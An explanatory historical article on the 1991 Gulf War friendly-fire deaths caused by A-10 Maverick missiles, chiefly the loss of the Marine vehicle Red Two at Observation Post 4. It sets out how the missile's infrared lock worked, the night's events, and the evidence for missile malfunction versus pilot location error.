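# Friendly-fire deaths from operator-locked Maverick missiles in the 1991 Gulf War

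## What does an operator do when locking a Maverick onto a target?

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is fire meant for the enemy that kills or wounds a force's own or allied troops. During the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, US Air Force A-10 attack aircraft killed sixteen allied servicemen with Maverick missiles in two strikes. On 29 January, a Maverick hit a US Marine Corps armoured vehicle west of Khafji, a Saudi town near the Kuwaiti border, and killed seven Marines. On 26 February, two more hit British Warrior armoured vehicles in southern Iraq and killed nine soldiers.

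The two strikes have different explanations. On 26 February the pilots mistook British vehicles for Iraqi ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), the official finding for the Marine vehicle is a missile malfunction, in which the Maverick apparently lost its lock on an Iraqi target and went astray. Some definitions of fratricide would exclude that case because of the malfunction. But in both strikes, a pilot picked one object on a cockpit screen and locked the missile onto it before firing, so a person, not the weapon, chose what to attack. How well that protects friendly troops depends on what a lock is.

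### The aircraft and the missile

The A-10 is a slow, single-seat jet built around a 30-millimetre cannon for destroying tanks. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the US Air Force's own study of the air war, it was the first aircraft the service designed specifically to support ground troops. The Air Force sent 132 A-10s to Saudi Arabia, plus twelve designated OA-10, whose pilots found targets and directed other aircraft onto them. A-10s mostly flew in pairs. One pilot stayed high to cover the other's attack, and then they switched places.

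The Maverick is a rocket-powered missile that weighs about 500 pounds. Its versions differ mainly in the seeker, the sensor in the nose that supplies the image and follows the target. The AGM-65B has a television camera, which needs daylight and contrast. The AGM-65D has an infrared seeker and has been in service since 1986, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-65 Maverick*. A-10s fired more than 90% of the Mavericks the Air Force used in the war, and about half of the ones they fired had infrared seekers.

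An infrared seeker detects small differences in temperature, and a mechanical scanner turns them into something like a black-and-white television picture on a cockpit screen. *The Many Battles of Maverick* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983), published while the missile was still in development, explained that a vehicle whose engine has been off for hours still gives off enough heat to show up. The tracker can lock onto objects hotter or colder than their surroundings. The seeker works well in deserts at night because sand cools faster than many of the objects on it.

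### From search to impact

An attack with a Maverick takes seven steps. The pilot finds the right area, notices an object there, judges what it is, places the seeker on it, locks, and launches. The missile then follows the object and steers into it.

According to *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, a pilot attacking a building with known coordinates can find the area by navigation. Vehicles move, so the pilot may have to search a wide stretch of ground for possible targets, then decide whether any of them is valid by working out what kind of vehicle it is, whether an earlier attack has already wrecked it, and whether it is a decoy.

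In practice, identifying a target depends heavily on flying to the right place. Colonel Thomas Ferguson, who ran the Maverick programme in the early 1980s, described the expected method to the magazine in 1983. Intelligence officers tell the pilot where enemy armour is. The pilot flies there, looks through the missile and, if the vehicles are in the expected sort of formation, can assume that they are the target. Ferguson called a battlefield crowded with targets "a critical assumption" of the scheme. The planners had in mind a Soviet armoured assault on western Europe, with thousands of vehicles coming from a known direction. The method makes sense in that setting, but a pilot over the wrong piece of desert who finds a plausible group of vehicles could, by the same reasoning, assume that they are the target.

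In the 1991 war, A-10 pilots found objects on the ground easily enough but had trouble identifying them. Iraqi anti-aircraft guns and heat-seeking missiles made flying below about 10,000 feet dangerous, and after the third day coalition aircraft attacked almost entirely from above that. Telling a tank or a self-propelled gun from a truck was "a constant challenge", according to the U.S. Air Force survey. Some flights dropped from 15,000 feet to between 5,000 and 8,000 for a closer look. Some pilots used binoculars, while others complained that the magnification was too weak or that the aircraft shook too much. Pilots of various aircraft told GAO that from high altitude they could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been hit. Telling one army's armoured vehicle from another's is harder still, because the differences in shape are smaller.

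The remaining steps are quick and mechanical by comparison. With the television model, the pilot centres cross hairs on the chosen object, locks on, and launches, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* fact sheet. The infrared model works much the same way. In 1991 a typical A-10 attack with the infrared Maverick began at 15,000 to 20,000 feet. The pilot dived at 20 to 30 degrees and fired one missile from four to five nautical miles away, roughly seven to nine kilometres. At 320 knots, about the speed at which pilots launched Mavericks in later trials, an A-10 covers a nautical mile in eleven seconds. A pilot who starts examining an object at eight nautical miles and fires at five has little more than half a minute to examine it and lock on while also flying the aircraft.

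All of this happens while the missile is still on the wing, so the procedure is called lock-on before launch. After launch, the missile guides itself, and the pilot can turn away at once or attack something else. Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2022) calls this "launch-and-leave", though the more common term is fire-and-forget. It protects the pilot, who doesn't have to stay within range of enemy guns. The Air Force wanted this enough to turn down the laser-guided Maverick that the Marines were buying, because somebody has to keep a laser beam on the target until that missile arrives.

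A pilot who realises the mistake a second after launch can do nothing about it, because the Maverick has no radio link to an operator. Any checking must therefore happen before launch. The US Navy's SLAM missile did have such a link, even though it used the same type of infrared seeker. It sent the seeker's picture back to an operator, who picked the aim point after launch. Navy aircraft fired seven SLAMs in the war.

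### The view through the missile

The infrared Maverick's seeker has a three-degree field of view, which the pilot can narrow to one and a half degrees for a more detailed picture. At a launch distance of four to five nautical miles, the wide setting covers a strip of ground about 390 to 485 metres across, and the narrow setting covers half that. The Warrior and the Marines' vehicle are each a little over six metres long. Seen from the side in the narrow view, either would take up between a thirtieth and a fortieth of the screen's width.

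Critics in the early 1980s said that using the missile was like "looking at the world through a drinking straw", and that all a pilot could see was bright spots. Air & Space Forces Magazine considered this unfair. In tapes it reviewed, an untrained eye could pick out tanks at considerable range, and a test pilot, Major Nick Nicolai, reported seeing columns of at least nine vehicles at once. Both sides were partly right, because distance widens the strip of ground in view but makes everything in it look smaller. A pilot far enough away to see how a whole column is arranged therefore sees each vehicle poorly.

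The Air Force also answered that pilots would seldom depend on the seeker to find targets, because intelligence reports, controllers and other sensors would bring them to the right place first. Ferguson called it a misconception that they would have to search a wide area with the missile. In 1991 one of the six A-10 squadrons in the Gulf came close to doing that. It flew only at night, and the A-10 had no night sensor of its own, so the squadron's pilots searched the desert with the picture from a Maverick under the wing. They also used it to find targets for their other weapons. Its nickname was the "poor man's FLIR", after the forward-looking infrared cameras on more expensive aircraft. Colonel Thomas Lyon, who flew eighteen A-10 missions in the war, compared it to "looking through a soda straw" but said it worked.

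The expensive cameras also had narrow views, but wider than the Maverick's. The infrared pod on the F-111F bomber had a wide setting of about 10 by 7.5 degrees, and a second crew member operated it. The A-10 pilot had to fly the aircraft, watch for ground fire and search the screen alone, sometimes with the help of flares dropped over the area. The picture on the screen came from one of the missiles, so the pilot lost it when that missile was fired.

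### What a lock consists of

When the pilot commands a lock, the missile's software finds the patch of the image that stands out from its background, calculates the patch's centre, and draws a rectangle around the patch. The edges of the rectangle are called the tracking gates. The software recalculates the centre for every frame of video, thirty times a second, and the missile steers towards it. Engineers who analysed test firings in 1998 described this procedure in Schafer Corporation's *USAF Weapon System Evaluation Program* (1999). One of the missiles they studied flew for 7.3 seconds, long enough for more than two hundred recalculations.

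The tracker uses only the position, size and contrast of the patch of heat. It does not compare the patch with a stored shape of a tank, and nothing in its calculation could represent "Iraqi" or "friend". In the 1970s an early version would follow hot rocks and cannon fire, as an Air Force general admitted in 1983. The manufacturer, Hughes, then replaced it with a digital tracker, which was far better at holding on to a patch of heat but had no more information about what the patch was. In one of the 1998 tests, a missile tracked a ground fire whose heat signature resembled a tank's, and the track stayed stable for the whole flight. In another series, two missiles hit the simulated buildings that the pilots had locked them onto, but these were the wrong buildings. The evaluators scored both as misses and attributed them to misidentification by the pilots.

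A good lock means that the seeker has found something on the ground distinct enough to follow and is following it. It does not show whether the pilot has identified the target correctly, because a friendly vehicle with a warm engine gives as good a lock as an enemy one. A missile can therefore work perfectly and still hit the wrong vehicle. Tracking errors can also send a missile away from a correctly identified target. If the patch jumps out of the gates or fades into the background, the seeker may break lock, meaning that it stops following the object, and the missile may then go somewhere nobody chose. In later test firings, some missiles also kept a steady track on a wrongly calculated point.

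In 1983, eight years before the war, the magazine stated that no device could distinguish an enemy tank from a friendly one at any reasonable distance, and that the pilot was responsible for selecting the target. Nicolai was confident that pilots could do this. He said they look at which way the vehicles point and how they are positioned relative to one another, as well as at the outline of a tank. He thought most attack pilots knew enough to tell Soviet armour from friendly, and that in most cases the Maverick's picture was as good as the naked eye for this purpose.

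That confidence had not been tested much. The Air Force reported a sixty to eighty per cent chance of acquiring a valid target in its trials, and said that pilots had no difficulty telling armoured vehicles from other vehicles or from burning wrecks. Those results don't show whether pilots could tell a friendly tank from an enemy one. The General Accounting Office objected at the time that the pilots had flown over the same small ranges repeatedly, with briefings that told them what to look for. The Air Force replied that pilots in a war would also know their area and have briefings, which is fair as long as the briefing is right and the pilot is in the area it covers. Nicolai himself would not have used the infrared Maverick when friendly troops were extremely close to the enemy, except in a dire emergency.

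### Keeping fire away from friendly troops

Because the missile could not protect friendly troops, their safety depended on procedure. Close air support is the military term for attacks on enemy forces so near to friendly ones that each mission has to be coordinated with what the troops are doing. Normally a forward air controller, on the ground with the troops or in an aircraft overhead, handles this and talks the pilot onto the target or marks it. More than 2,000 controllers eventually moved out with coalition ground units. OA-10 pilots did the job from the air, marking targets with rockets and cannon fire, but only by day. A-10s also carried a device that could detect the reflection of a laser someone else pointed at the target. This would have shown the pilot which object the controller meant, but very few pilots got the chance to use it in close support.

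Controllers did not oversee every attack. Ground commanders drew a fire support coordination line ahead of their own troops. Pilots had to coordinate with the ground commander before attacking short of the line. Beyond it, they could attack without consulting the ground force first, provided the effects did not reach back to the line. Staffs disagreed about whether "close air support" meant everything short of the line or only missions under a controller. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, this disagreement mattered because the answer decided who picked the targets. At night, A-10s could use Mavericks only if friendly troops were more than two kilometres away, and the cannon only if they were more than one kilometre away. All these rules depend on the pilot knowing where the aircraft and the friendly troops are, and a mistake about either can make them fail.

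The last safeguard was to mark the vehicles. Syrian and Egyptian units in the coalition drove Soviet-built tanks that resembled Iraqi ones, so even an expert could not rely on shape alone to tell them apart. Crews painted luminous V shapes on their vehicles and attached fluorescent orange sheets known as air recognition panels. The coalition also handed out more than 15,000 small infrared beacons, and the US Army rushed over 7,500 hand-held satellite navigation sets to its units so that they could report their own positions correctly.

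Most of these markings were meant for the human eye, but a six-metre vehicle looks small from seven kilometres away, and an orange sheet on it is even harder to see. The markings helped even less on the Maverick's screen. The seeker makes its picture from heat, and a cloth panel at the same temperature as the armour beneath it hardly changes that picture. The beacons gave off a kind of infrared light that night-vision goggles detect but a heat-sensing seeker does not, and the A-10's cockpit lighting was not yet compatible with goggles. In its July 1991 interim assessment of the war, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon judged the coalition's procedures and equipment against friendly fire "only marginally effective".

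## What happened to the Marine vehicle at Observation Post 4?

A-10s attacked Marines near the Kuwaiti border twice in the week before 29 January. According to the Pentagon's list of friendly-fire incidents, which Stars and Stripes (1991) printed that August, an A-10 fired on a 1st Marine Division observation post on 23 January without hurting anyone. The next day an A-10 strafed a Humvee and a five-ton truck about sixty miles west of Khafji, wounding a Marine and a sailor.

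The Marines' own account of 23 January is different. According to *With the I Marine Expeditionary Force in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, a volume of the U.S. Marine Corps series *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, two A-10s strafed Marine reconnaissance vehicles south of the border. An airborne command post, which assigned targets on behalf of the coalition's air commander, had cleared the pilots to attack a small convoy in southern Kuwait. This sounds more like the Pentagon's entry for 24 January, so one of the dates may be wrong. If the account is otherwise right, the pilots made a location error, looking for their target in the wrong place and attacking vehicles in Saudi Arabia instead of Kuwait.

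Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, who commanded the Marine force, responded by moving the fire support coordination line five kilometres north. Pilots attacking south of the line now had to work under a Marine forward air controller, and the airborne command post was no longer supposed to send A-10s against vehicles near the border on its own. Seven Marines still died at Observation Post 4 on 29 January, although the A-10s there were working under a Marine controller on the ground, as Boomer had intended.

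### The Iraqi attack and the first Marine loss

Two Marine Corps histories describe the battle in detail. *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, another volume of the same series, is based mainly on the task force's operations journal and an interview with the company commander, Captain Roger Pollard, a week after the battle. Pollard later published an article that "varied slightly" from the interview, according to the book's endnotes. *U.S. Marines in Battle Al Khafji* is a battle study the Marine Corps published in 2008. The two histories agree on the outline but disagree on many details, as one would expect of a night battle.

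Observation Post 4 was a two-storey Saudi police fort at the south-western corner of Kuwait. A sand wall up to fifteen feet high ran along the frontier, and the fort stood at one of the few gaps in it. The Iraqis sent an armoured brigade at this gap to draw attention away from their main attack on Khafji.

A reconnaissance platoon under Lieutenant Steven Ross held the fort and the sand wall on either side of it. The platoon's machine guns and shoulder-fired rockets could not stop a serious tank attack. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Gulf War, 1990–1991*, the plan was to fall back to vehicles parked behind a bank of sand about 500 metres to the rear and drive away while calling in air strikes.

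Pollard's Company D arrived that afternoon to support them. Most of its vehicles were LAV-25s, light armoured vehicles with a 25-millimetre cannon. It also had seven LAV-ATs, which carried thermal sights and launchers for the TOW anti-tank missile. Pollard determined the company's position with a satellite navigation receiver and went to see Ross, but did not learn that the platoon had its own vehicles.

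The Iraqis appeared at around 8 p.m. According to the division history, Pollard's company spotted about fifty vehicles at 7:26. According to the battle study, Ross heard tracked vehicles at 8:00 but couldn't reach anyone by radio, probably because of Iraqi jamming. He didn't reach Pollard until 8:30. One of Ross's teams then fired on the tanks instead of withdrawing as planned, and the tanks fired back. Ross sent up a red distress signal. Pollard thought the platoon might be stranded and took part of the company forward to get it out.

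Several LAV-ATs went with them. An LAV-AT has to stop to fire, so half of them would halt to cover the others, and then they would swap. The vehicles fired TOW missiles, which trail a wire and are steered by the gunner, who holds the sight on the target until the missile hits. One crew got permission to fire at what they took for an Iraqi tank. Their missile went through the rear hatch of another LAV-AT, "Green Two", a few hundred yards in front. It set off the sixteen missiles stored inside and killed the whole crew: Corporal Ismael Cotto, Private First Class Scott Schroeder, and Lance Corporals David Snyder and Daniel Walker. It is unclear from either history whether the gunner had mistaken Green Two for the tank or the missile hit it on the way to something else.

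At first the company did not know what had happened. Pollard thought Iraqi tanks had fired missiles. According to the division history, the company's second-in-command, Lieutenant Scott Williams, saw the TOW hit and confirmed the loss. According to the battle study, however, the company was unsure of the loss until morning, because the explosion left too little wreckage to see through night-vision devices, and the vehicle's silence could have meant only that its radio was broken.

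After the loss, Ross became convinced that Company D would shoot at the reconnaissance platoon next, and he took the platoon off the battlefield. Pollard became reluctant to use TOWs and fired only one more volley, later in the evening. Without them, the company had only its cannon, which could not penetrate a T-55 tank, and whatever air support it could get.

### Marking tanks for the aircraft

Aircraft began arriving at about 9:30 p.m. According to an Air Force study quoted in the battle study, four A-10s, two F-15Es, two F-16Cs and three AC-130 gunships had reached the post by 11 p.m. The first aircraft to attack in support of Pollard's company was a Marine F/A-18, whose crew could see the Iraqi tanks by the light of one already burning.

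Pollard worked out a way to mark targets for the A-10s with gunfire. An LAV-AT crew found a tank with their thermal sight and corrected the aim of a single LAV-25 until its shells were hitting. The rest of the section or platoon then fired at the same spot. The shells did little damage to a tank, but hundreds of small flashes on its armour outlined it for the pilots. This worked well for a while. Lieutenant David Kendall, another officer in the company, recalled that pilots followed the tracers down to the tanks and hit them. Two Iraqi crews panicked under the combined fire, drove into the sand wall and abandoned their tanks, which the Marines found in working order the next day.

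Corporal Russell Zawalick, whom the division history calls Sergeant Swalick, was talking to the pilots. That night was his first time controlling aircraft with live ammunition, and Williams was there to guide him. The importance of his inexperience is easy to overstate, because the earlier strikes had gone well under the same two men, and neither history's account of their instructions during the fatal strike contains an obvious mistake.

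But the method only worked if the pilot could see small flashes from the air and recognise which ones were the mark. Tracers were also flying in both directions, and Pollard later wrote that "you could not see the enemy, just his fire."

### The flare and the missile

Several Iraqi tanks then tried to get round the company's right flank, and Pollard pulled the vehicles back twice, about 1,000 metres each time. At 10:30 p.m. the last pair of A-10s arrived. According to the division history, the pilots radioed that they were having trouble seeing anything on the ground. Company D marked a T-55 with tracers twice, but the lead pilot could not find it either time.

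The lead pilot then offered to drop a flare so that the controller could give the tank's direction and distance from it. The idea was reasonable because the two men had no landmark that both could see in the dark, but it depended on the flare landing in a useful place.

The flare landed a few metres behind one of Pollard's vehicles, an LAV-25 known as "Red Two", near the end of the line. According to the battle study, Zawalick told the pilot that the flare had marked a friendly position and directed him from there towards the enemy. In the division history, the controller reported that the tank was 1,000 metres north-east of the flare, but that account includes no warning that Marines were next to the flare. Neither history includes a reply from the aircraft, so it is unclear whether both pilots heard and understood the correction.

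While Zawalick was talking, a rifleman jumped out of Red Two to bury the flare. As he did so, an A-10 fired a Maverick that destroyed Red Two. The time between the flare and the missile was therefore long enough for a radio message and for a man to climb out of a vehicle, but probably not much longer. A correction that reached the pilot after launch would have come too late.

The missile killed Lance Corporals Frank Allen, Thomas Jenkins, Michael Linderman, James Lumpkins and Dion Stephenson, Corporal Stephen Bentzlin and Sergeant Garett Mongrella. The driver survived after the explosion threw him out of the vehicle. The division history records eight crewmen, one of whom survived, but the Pentagon's list has seven dead and two wounded. The second wounded man may have been the rifleman who got out, but none of these accounts identifies him.

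The distances are harder to reconcile. A tank 1,000 metres from the flare was also about 1,000 metres from Red Two. If the two-kilometre limit for using Mavericks at night already applied on 29 January, the attack was too close to the Marines even if everything had gone to plan. But an investigation cited in the expeditionary force history put Red Two about 6,000 metres from the target the pilot meant to hit. Either the pilot was aiming at something other than the tank the controller had described, or one of the figures is wrong. The official finding that the missile probably malfunctioned doesn't settle which target it was supposed to follow.

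### Which aircraft fired?

According to the division history, the second of two A-10s fired the missile, after the lead pilot had done the talking and announced the flare. In the battle study, "a Thunderbolt" dropped the flare, Zawalick corrected "the A-10", and "the A-10" fired, so a reader would probably assume that one A-10 did everything.

Two Marine officers support the division history's version. Captain Michael Shupp commanded Company A, which had moved to within sight of Pollard's vehicles. He reported seeing the first A-10 drop the flare and the second fire its missile, followed by the explosion. Williams reported separately that the explosion coincided with the second A-10's run. This version also fits the A-10 pilots' usual practice of taking turns to attack. The battle study is less specific but does not contradict it. Most likely, the leader dropped the flare and the wingman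 fired, but both witnesses were on the ground on a very dark night, and neither history includes an account from the pilots.

If that is right, the wingman locked the missile, not the leader, who had twice failed to find the tank and then asked for directions from the flare. The wingman would have needed to hear the controller's correction, connect it with the right flare, and then find a tank that the leader had been unable to see. With one aircraft, the same pilot would have dropped the flare, heard that it was in the wrong place, and chosen what to lock onto. The second aircraft adds another point at which a misunderstanding could have occurred, though that doesn't show that one did.

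### The rest of the night

Pollard was watching for the flare to land in front of the company when Red Two blew up. "It was the only time I got scared," he said afterwards. He thought Iraqi tanks had come round the side and were firing into the line. The direction of the explosion is uncertain, because the division history places Red Two on the left flank but Pollard remembered the explosion on his right. After keeping off the radio for almost two hours of fighting, everyone in the company began talking on it at once. A sweep with the thermal sights found no Iraqi vehicles nearby, and reports from Williams and Shupp then pointed to the A-10.

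Company D withdrew towards Company A, which took over the position and searched for survivors. The search was slow because anything that moved in the desert looked suspicious. Between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., Company B, 25 kilometres to the south, reported five sightings of possible enemy vehicles, and its commander aimed artillery at one of them. All five turned out to be Marines from Companies A and D.

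Around 4 a.m. one of Shupp's sections found Red Two, with the driver burned and cut but alive. Shupp called for a helicopter but cancelled it within ten minutes, once a medic had stabilised the driver. After daylight the Marines found what was left of Green Two. According to the battle study, the Iraqis lost about 22 tanks and armoured personnel carriers at the post. None of the eleven Marines who died there were killed by Iraqi fire.

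### Changes to who controlled the aircraft

The Marines then changed the arrangements again. Each airborne command post now carried a Marine liaison officer who was also a qualified forward air controller. These officers controlled four adjoining "kill boxes", map rectangles where aircraft could be sent to hunt for targets. The boxes covered the heel of Kuwait and Kuwait City, where the Marines expected to fight. The expeditionary force history describes the change as informal. It also records that, as a new general practice, only Marine aircraft would attack targets near Marine troops.

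These measures failed to prevent another friendly-fire attack three nights later, on 1 February. The crew of a Marine A-6E bomber detected moving vehicles that they took to be in southern Kuwait, and a Marine controller aboard the airborne command post cleared them to attack. Having a Marine in the command post could help establish where Marine units were, but the post had no radar to check the bomber's position, and the crew did not check it themselves. According to the same history, they dropped cluster munitions on a Marine convoy south of the border, killing one Marine and seriously injuring two. The history describes much the same error on 23 January, but this time both the controller and the crew were Marines.

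Boomer then asked six officers and a civilian scientist to study the incidents. This "Tiger Team" identified three problems:

- Commanders, aircrew and controllers did not know well enough what was going on around them.
- There was no battlefield system for telling friend from foe.
- Pilots had no visible reference points on the ground at night.

The third fairly describes what the A-10 pilots faced at Observation Post 4. The team recommended wider use of a radio system that tracked the positions of Marine units, and said that headquarters still working from paper maps should plot those positions more often. It also wanted to give the centre that directed air support a live display of the aircraft overhead, but there was no time to install one.

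General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, proposed the V shapes and orange panels, along with chemical lights and thermal tape. The division history presents his proposal as a result of the losses at Observation Post 4. The Tiger Team thought the markings might help ground troops recognise one another but would do little for pilots. Major General James Myatt, who commanded the 1st Marine Division, said in an interview that the U.S. Marine Corps later reprinted that the panels "don't help at night." For the ground offensive, his troops tried infrared beacons that pointed straight up. These were so bright that they also lit up the vehicles for any Iraqi with night-vision goggles, and the crews switched them off after the first night.

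## Did the missile fail at Observation Post 4, or was it locked onto the wrong vehicle?

In February 1991 the Pentagon blamed misidentification for the loss of Red Two, the vehicle in which the seven Marines died. In August it blamed the missile, which matches the finding of an investigation by the I Marine Expeditionary Force, Boomer's command. Two Marine Corps histories cite that investigation, but each gives it only a sentence, so anyone judging the finding has to rely largely on the circumstances of the strike.

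### How the official account changed

Three days after the battle, officials still doubted that American fire had killed anyone at the post. The first official line on 1 February was "We believe it didn't happen", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), although a military team was already investigating. The same day, Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, director of operations for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that he was "by no means sure" friendly fire was responsible. The Roanoke Times' *'Friendly Fire' May Have Killed Marines*, which reported Kelly's remark, also quoted a 1st Marine Division officer in Saudi Arabia, who said that investigators were considering a missile from a US aircraft as a possible cause.

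By 3 February the Pentagon had changed its position. A Navy chronology on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's online archive of Gulf War documents, records an announcement that a US aircraft had hit Red Two by accident. The Pentagon said the pilot had misidentified the vehicle in very close combat, with similar-looking Iraqi armour nearby. In the same announcement it said Iraqi fire had killed the other four Marines, but a Marine TOW missile had killed them. The Pentagon clearly did not yet know what had happened that night, so its explanation for Red Two deserves little weight on its own.

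The Marine investigators concluded that a malfunction of the Maverick was the "most likely cause", according to the U.S. Marine Corps battle study. The Pentagon released its list of friendly-fire incidents on 13 August, and the version Stars and Stripes printed two days later stated without qualification that the missile "malfunctioned in flight". A photo caption in the battle study also omits the uncertainty. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote more cautiously in December 1991 that the missile "apparently lost its lock" on an Iraqi target. That claim is narrower and does not necessarily imply a malfunction, because a working seeker can lose a target that fades into its background.

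Some evidence weighs against reading the August wording as just a cover story for a pilot's mistake. On the same list, the Pentagon admitted misidentification in several other incidents, including the Marine A-6E attack a few nights later. It had also just raised its count of Americans killed by friendly fire from 11 to 35, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reported. The malfunction finding came from the Marines, who had lost the men, not from the Air Force, whose pilot had fired. But a malfunction also cleared the Marine controller of any part in the deaths.

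The cause affected how the military classified the deaths. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprinted the Pentagon list and noted that the narrowest definition of fratricide, then used by the US Army's training command, excluded deaths from faulty missiles. These counted as accidents because nobody had deliberately fired in the belief that the target was the enemy. That reasoning fits a missile that goes off by itself better than this one, which a pilot fired on purpose at something he took to be Iraqi.

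Time magazine published the most specific account. It reported that the A-10 pilot fired the Maverick at an Iraqi tank, but the hot exhaust of a Marine vehicle between the aircraft and the tank diverted the missile, which hit the vehicle's left rear side. This account of how the missile went wrong can be checked against the distances.

### What the distance makes less likely

According to the U.S. Marine Corps history of the expeditionary force, investigators put Red Two about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target. Whether the pilot could have mistaken one for the other, or the missile could have homed in on the wrong one, depends on how far apart they looked from the air.

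The tangent of the angle at which a pilot looks down at an object on the ground is the aircraft's altitude divided by the ground distance to the object. If the A-10 was at 1,500 metres, with the target 10 kilometres ahead and Red Two 4 kilometres ahead on the same line, the pilot would look down about 8.5 degrees at the target and about 20.6 degrees at Red Two, a difference of about 12 degrees. From 300 metres, the difference would be about 2.6 degrees.

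These altitudes and ranges are assumptions, because neither history gives the real ones. The table adds a third case based on the usual A-10 attack of 1991, a dive of about 25 degrees with a launch from four and a half nautical miles. It also shows the angles if Red Two was only 1,000 metres from the target, the distance the controller gave between the flare and the Iraqi tank.

| Assumed altitude | Assumed ground distance to target | Angle if Red Two was 6,000 m nearer | Angle if Red Two was 1,000 m nearer |
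|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 km | 2.6° | 0.2° |
| 1,500 m | 10 km | 12° | 0.9° |
| 3,500 m | 7.5 km | 42° | 3.3° |

At 1,500 metres, the 12-degree gap is four times the width of the seeker's three-degree picture, so the pilot could not have seen both objects at once. At 300 metres both would just fit, but only if the seeker pointed somewhere between them. A pilot centres the chosen object before locking, which puts anything more than 1.5 degrees away from it off the screen. If Red Two was off to one side instead of on the same line, the gap would be wider still, about 31 degrees for a target 10 kilometres away.

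The Pentagon's explanation in February was roughly that the pilot looked at a Marine vehicle and an Iraqi tank side by side and chose the wrong one. That is probably not what happened if the 6,000-metre figure is right. Company D also found no Iraqi vehicles nearby when it searched with its thermal sights after the explosion.

The same geometry is a problem for Time's account. The exhaust could pull the missile off a tank it was tracking only if the exhaust was in the seeker's view. In the 1,500-metre example, the exhaust starts 12 degrees away from the tank, and the angle grows to about 22 degrees after the missile has flown two kilometres straight towards the tank. The seeker would have to lose the tank and then swing a long way before it could find the vehicle. Time's account is much easier to believe at 1,000 metres' separation, because the tank and the vehicle could appear in the same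 picture, but then a pilot could also have picked the wrong one.

The geometry is consistent with a location error, in which the pilot was searching the wrong piece of ground. A pilot making that mistake would not need both objects in view, because he could point the seeker at Red Two while believing he was looking at a spot 6,000 metres away. The investigators' figure is the distance to the pilot's intended target, which they could have known only from his own account or a recording that bore it out. A gap of 6,000 metres between the intended target and the impact could equally mean that the missile strayed that far or that the pilot was looking that far from where he thought he was looking.

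The company's position may help explain the conflict between 1,000 and 6,000 metres. Earlier in the fight, the company was about 3,000 metres south-west of the police fort, according to the division history on GulfLINK. It then withdrew twice, adding about 2,000 metres, which agrees with the battle study's figure of roughly 5,000 metres from the post. A target 6,000 metres from Red Two could therefore have been close to the fort or just across the border, where there was plenty of Iraqi armour. Both figures could be right if the controller was describing a nearby T-55 and the pilot was attacking something near the fort. In that case, the two men were talking about different targets before the pilot fired, whether or not the missile then failed.

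### Why that vehicle?

A missile that had lost all guidance would have been very unlikely to hit Red Two by chance. Company D had about 25 vehicles left. If each one presented 50 square metres to a falling missile, which is a generous assumption, and the missile could come down anywhere within 6,000 metres of its target, the chance of hitting any of the vehicles would be about one in 90,000.

The missile was probably following a source of heat when it struck. People ask whether it failed only because it hit a vehicle, so an estimate of the chance of a random hit has to include all the Mavericks that missed during the war. US forces fired 5,278 Mavericks, and the Air Force said that 90% hit their targets, which would leave more than 500 misses. If all of those had flown off at random next to a company like Pollard's, the chance of even one hitting a vehicle would be less than one in a hundred.

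The missile also struck the vehicle that had a flare burning a few metres behind it. If a stray missile had homed in on one of the company's vehicles regardless of the flare, the chance of it hitting that one would have been about 1 in 25. Position could raise that chance, since Red Two was near the end of the line and might have been closest to the missile's path. Still, the odds are low enough to suggest that the flare had something to do with the hit. Hot exhaust is a weaker explanation because every vehicle with its engine running produces it. Time described a hit on the left rear, which would fit a missile steering towards the flare at least as well as one steering towards the exhaust.

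The flare could have misled either the pilot or the missile. On the pilot's screen it would have been a very bright spot with a vehicle next to it. The company had used tracers to mark targets all evening, but the flare was only a reference point to measure from. A pilot who missed the controller's correction, or heard it too late, could have mistaken the vehicle beside the flare for the target. But the A-10 pilots had dropped the flare themselves and told the controller what it was for, so both should have known that it was not a target marker.

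Alternatively, the pilot may have locked onto an Iraqi tank, and the seeker may then have lost it and locked onto the flare or the vehicle instead. But the flare had to be in view when the lock failed, and with a 6,000-metre separation it almost certainly was not. The investigators' distance is therefore evidence against the simplest kind of malfunction as well as the simplest kind of misidentification. At that distance, a malfunction requires the seeker to lose its target and then find a new heat source that happens to be Red Two or its flare, while a location error requires only one event.

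That does not mean the location error explanation is correct. The A-10s had dropped the flare because the lead pilot could not find the target, and both pilots may well have been careful about what they locked onto next. The seeker could also have slipped off the tank just before launch without the pilot noticing, which would fall somewhere between pilot error and missile failure.

### What later test firings can and cannot show

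In 1998, Schafer Corporation engineers analysed Maverick test firings and found a fault in the tracking of the AGM-65G, a later infrared version with a heavier warhead. Since 1993 the Air Force had fired 90 of these missiles at tank-sized targets, using the mode that follows the centre of a patch of heat. Of these, 50 hit, 26 missed and 14 flew over the target.

The engineers traced the overflights to the tracking gates, which form a rectangle around the target. The rectangle has to grow as the missile approaches and the target fills more of the picture. On the G version it grew about a third as fast as on the older AGM-65D, so in the last moments of flight it covered only part of the target. The software then calculated the centre of that part and steered the missile towards the wrong point.

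In one firing, the gates slid off the target's true centre 0.17 seconds before the missile passed over it. The missile had averaged about 360 metres a second, so it was roughly 60 metres away. It kept guiding steadily to the wrong point and hit the ground there, and its telemetry showed no break in lock. On paper, the two versions used identical equations for the growth of the gates, and engineers found the difference only when they tested actual missiles.

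This fault cannot explain the strike at Observation Post 4. The missile there was an AGM-65D, according to the later court case, and the D version did not have the fault. The fault also appears only at the end of a flight, when the target is large in the picture, so it makes a missile miss by a short distance and could not send one 6,000 metres off course.

The study does show how hard it is to diagnose a Maverick malfunction. The Air Force had the seeker's video, data transmitted from the missile in flight, and surveyed impact points, and it still took about five years to find the cause. Missiles in combat do not carry that equipment, so if a D-model missile had a tracking error in 1991, the Marine investigators would have had to infer it from wreckage and witnesses.

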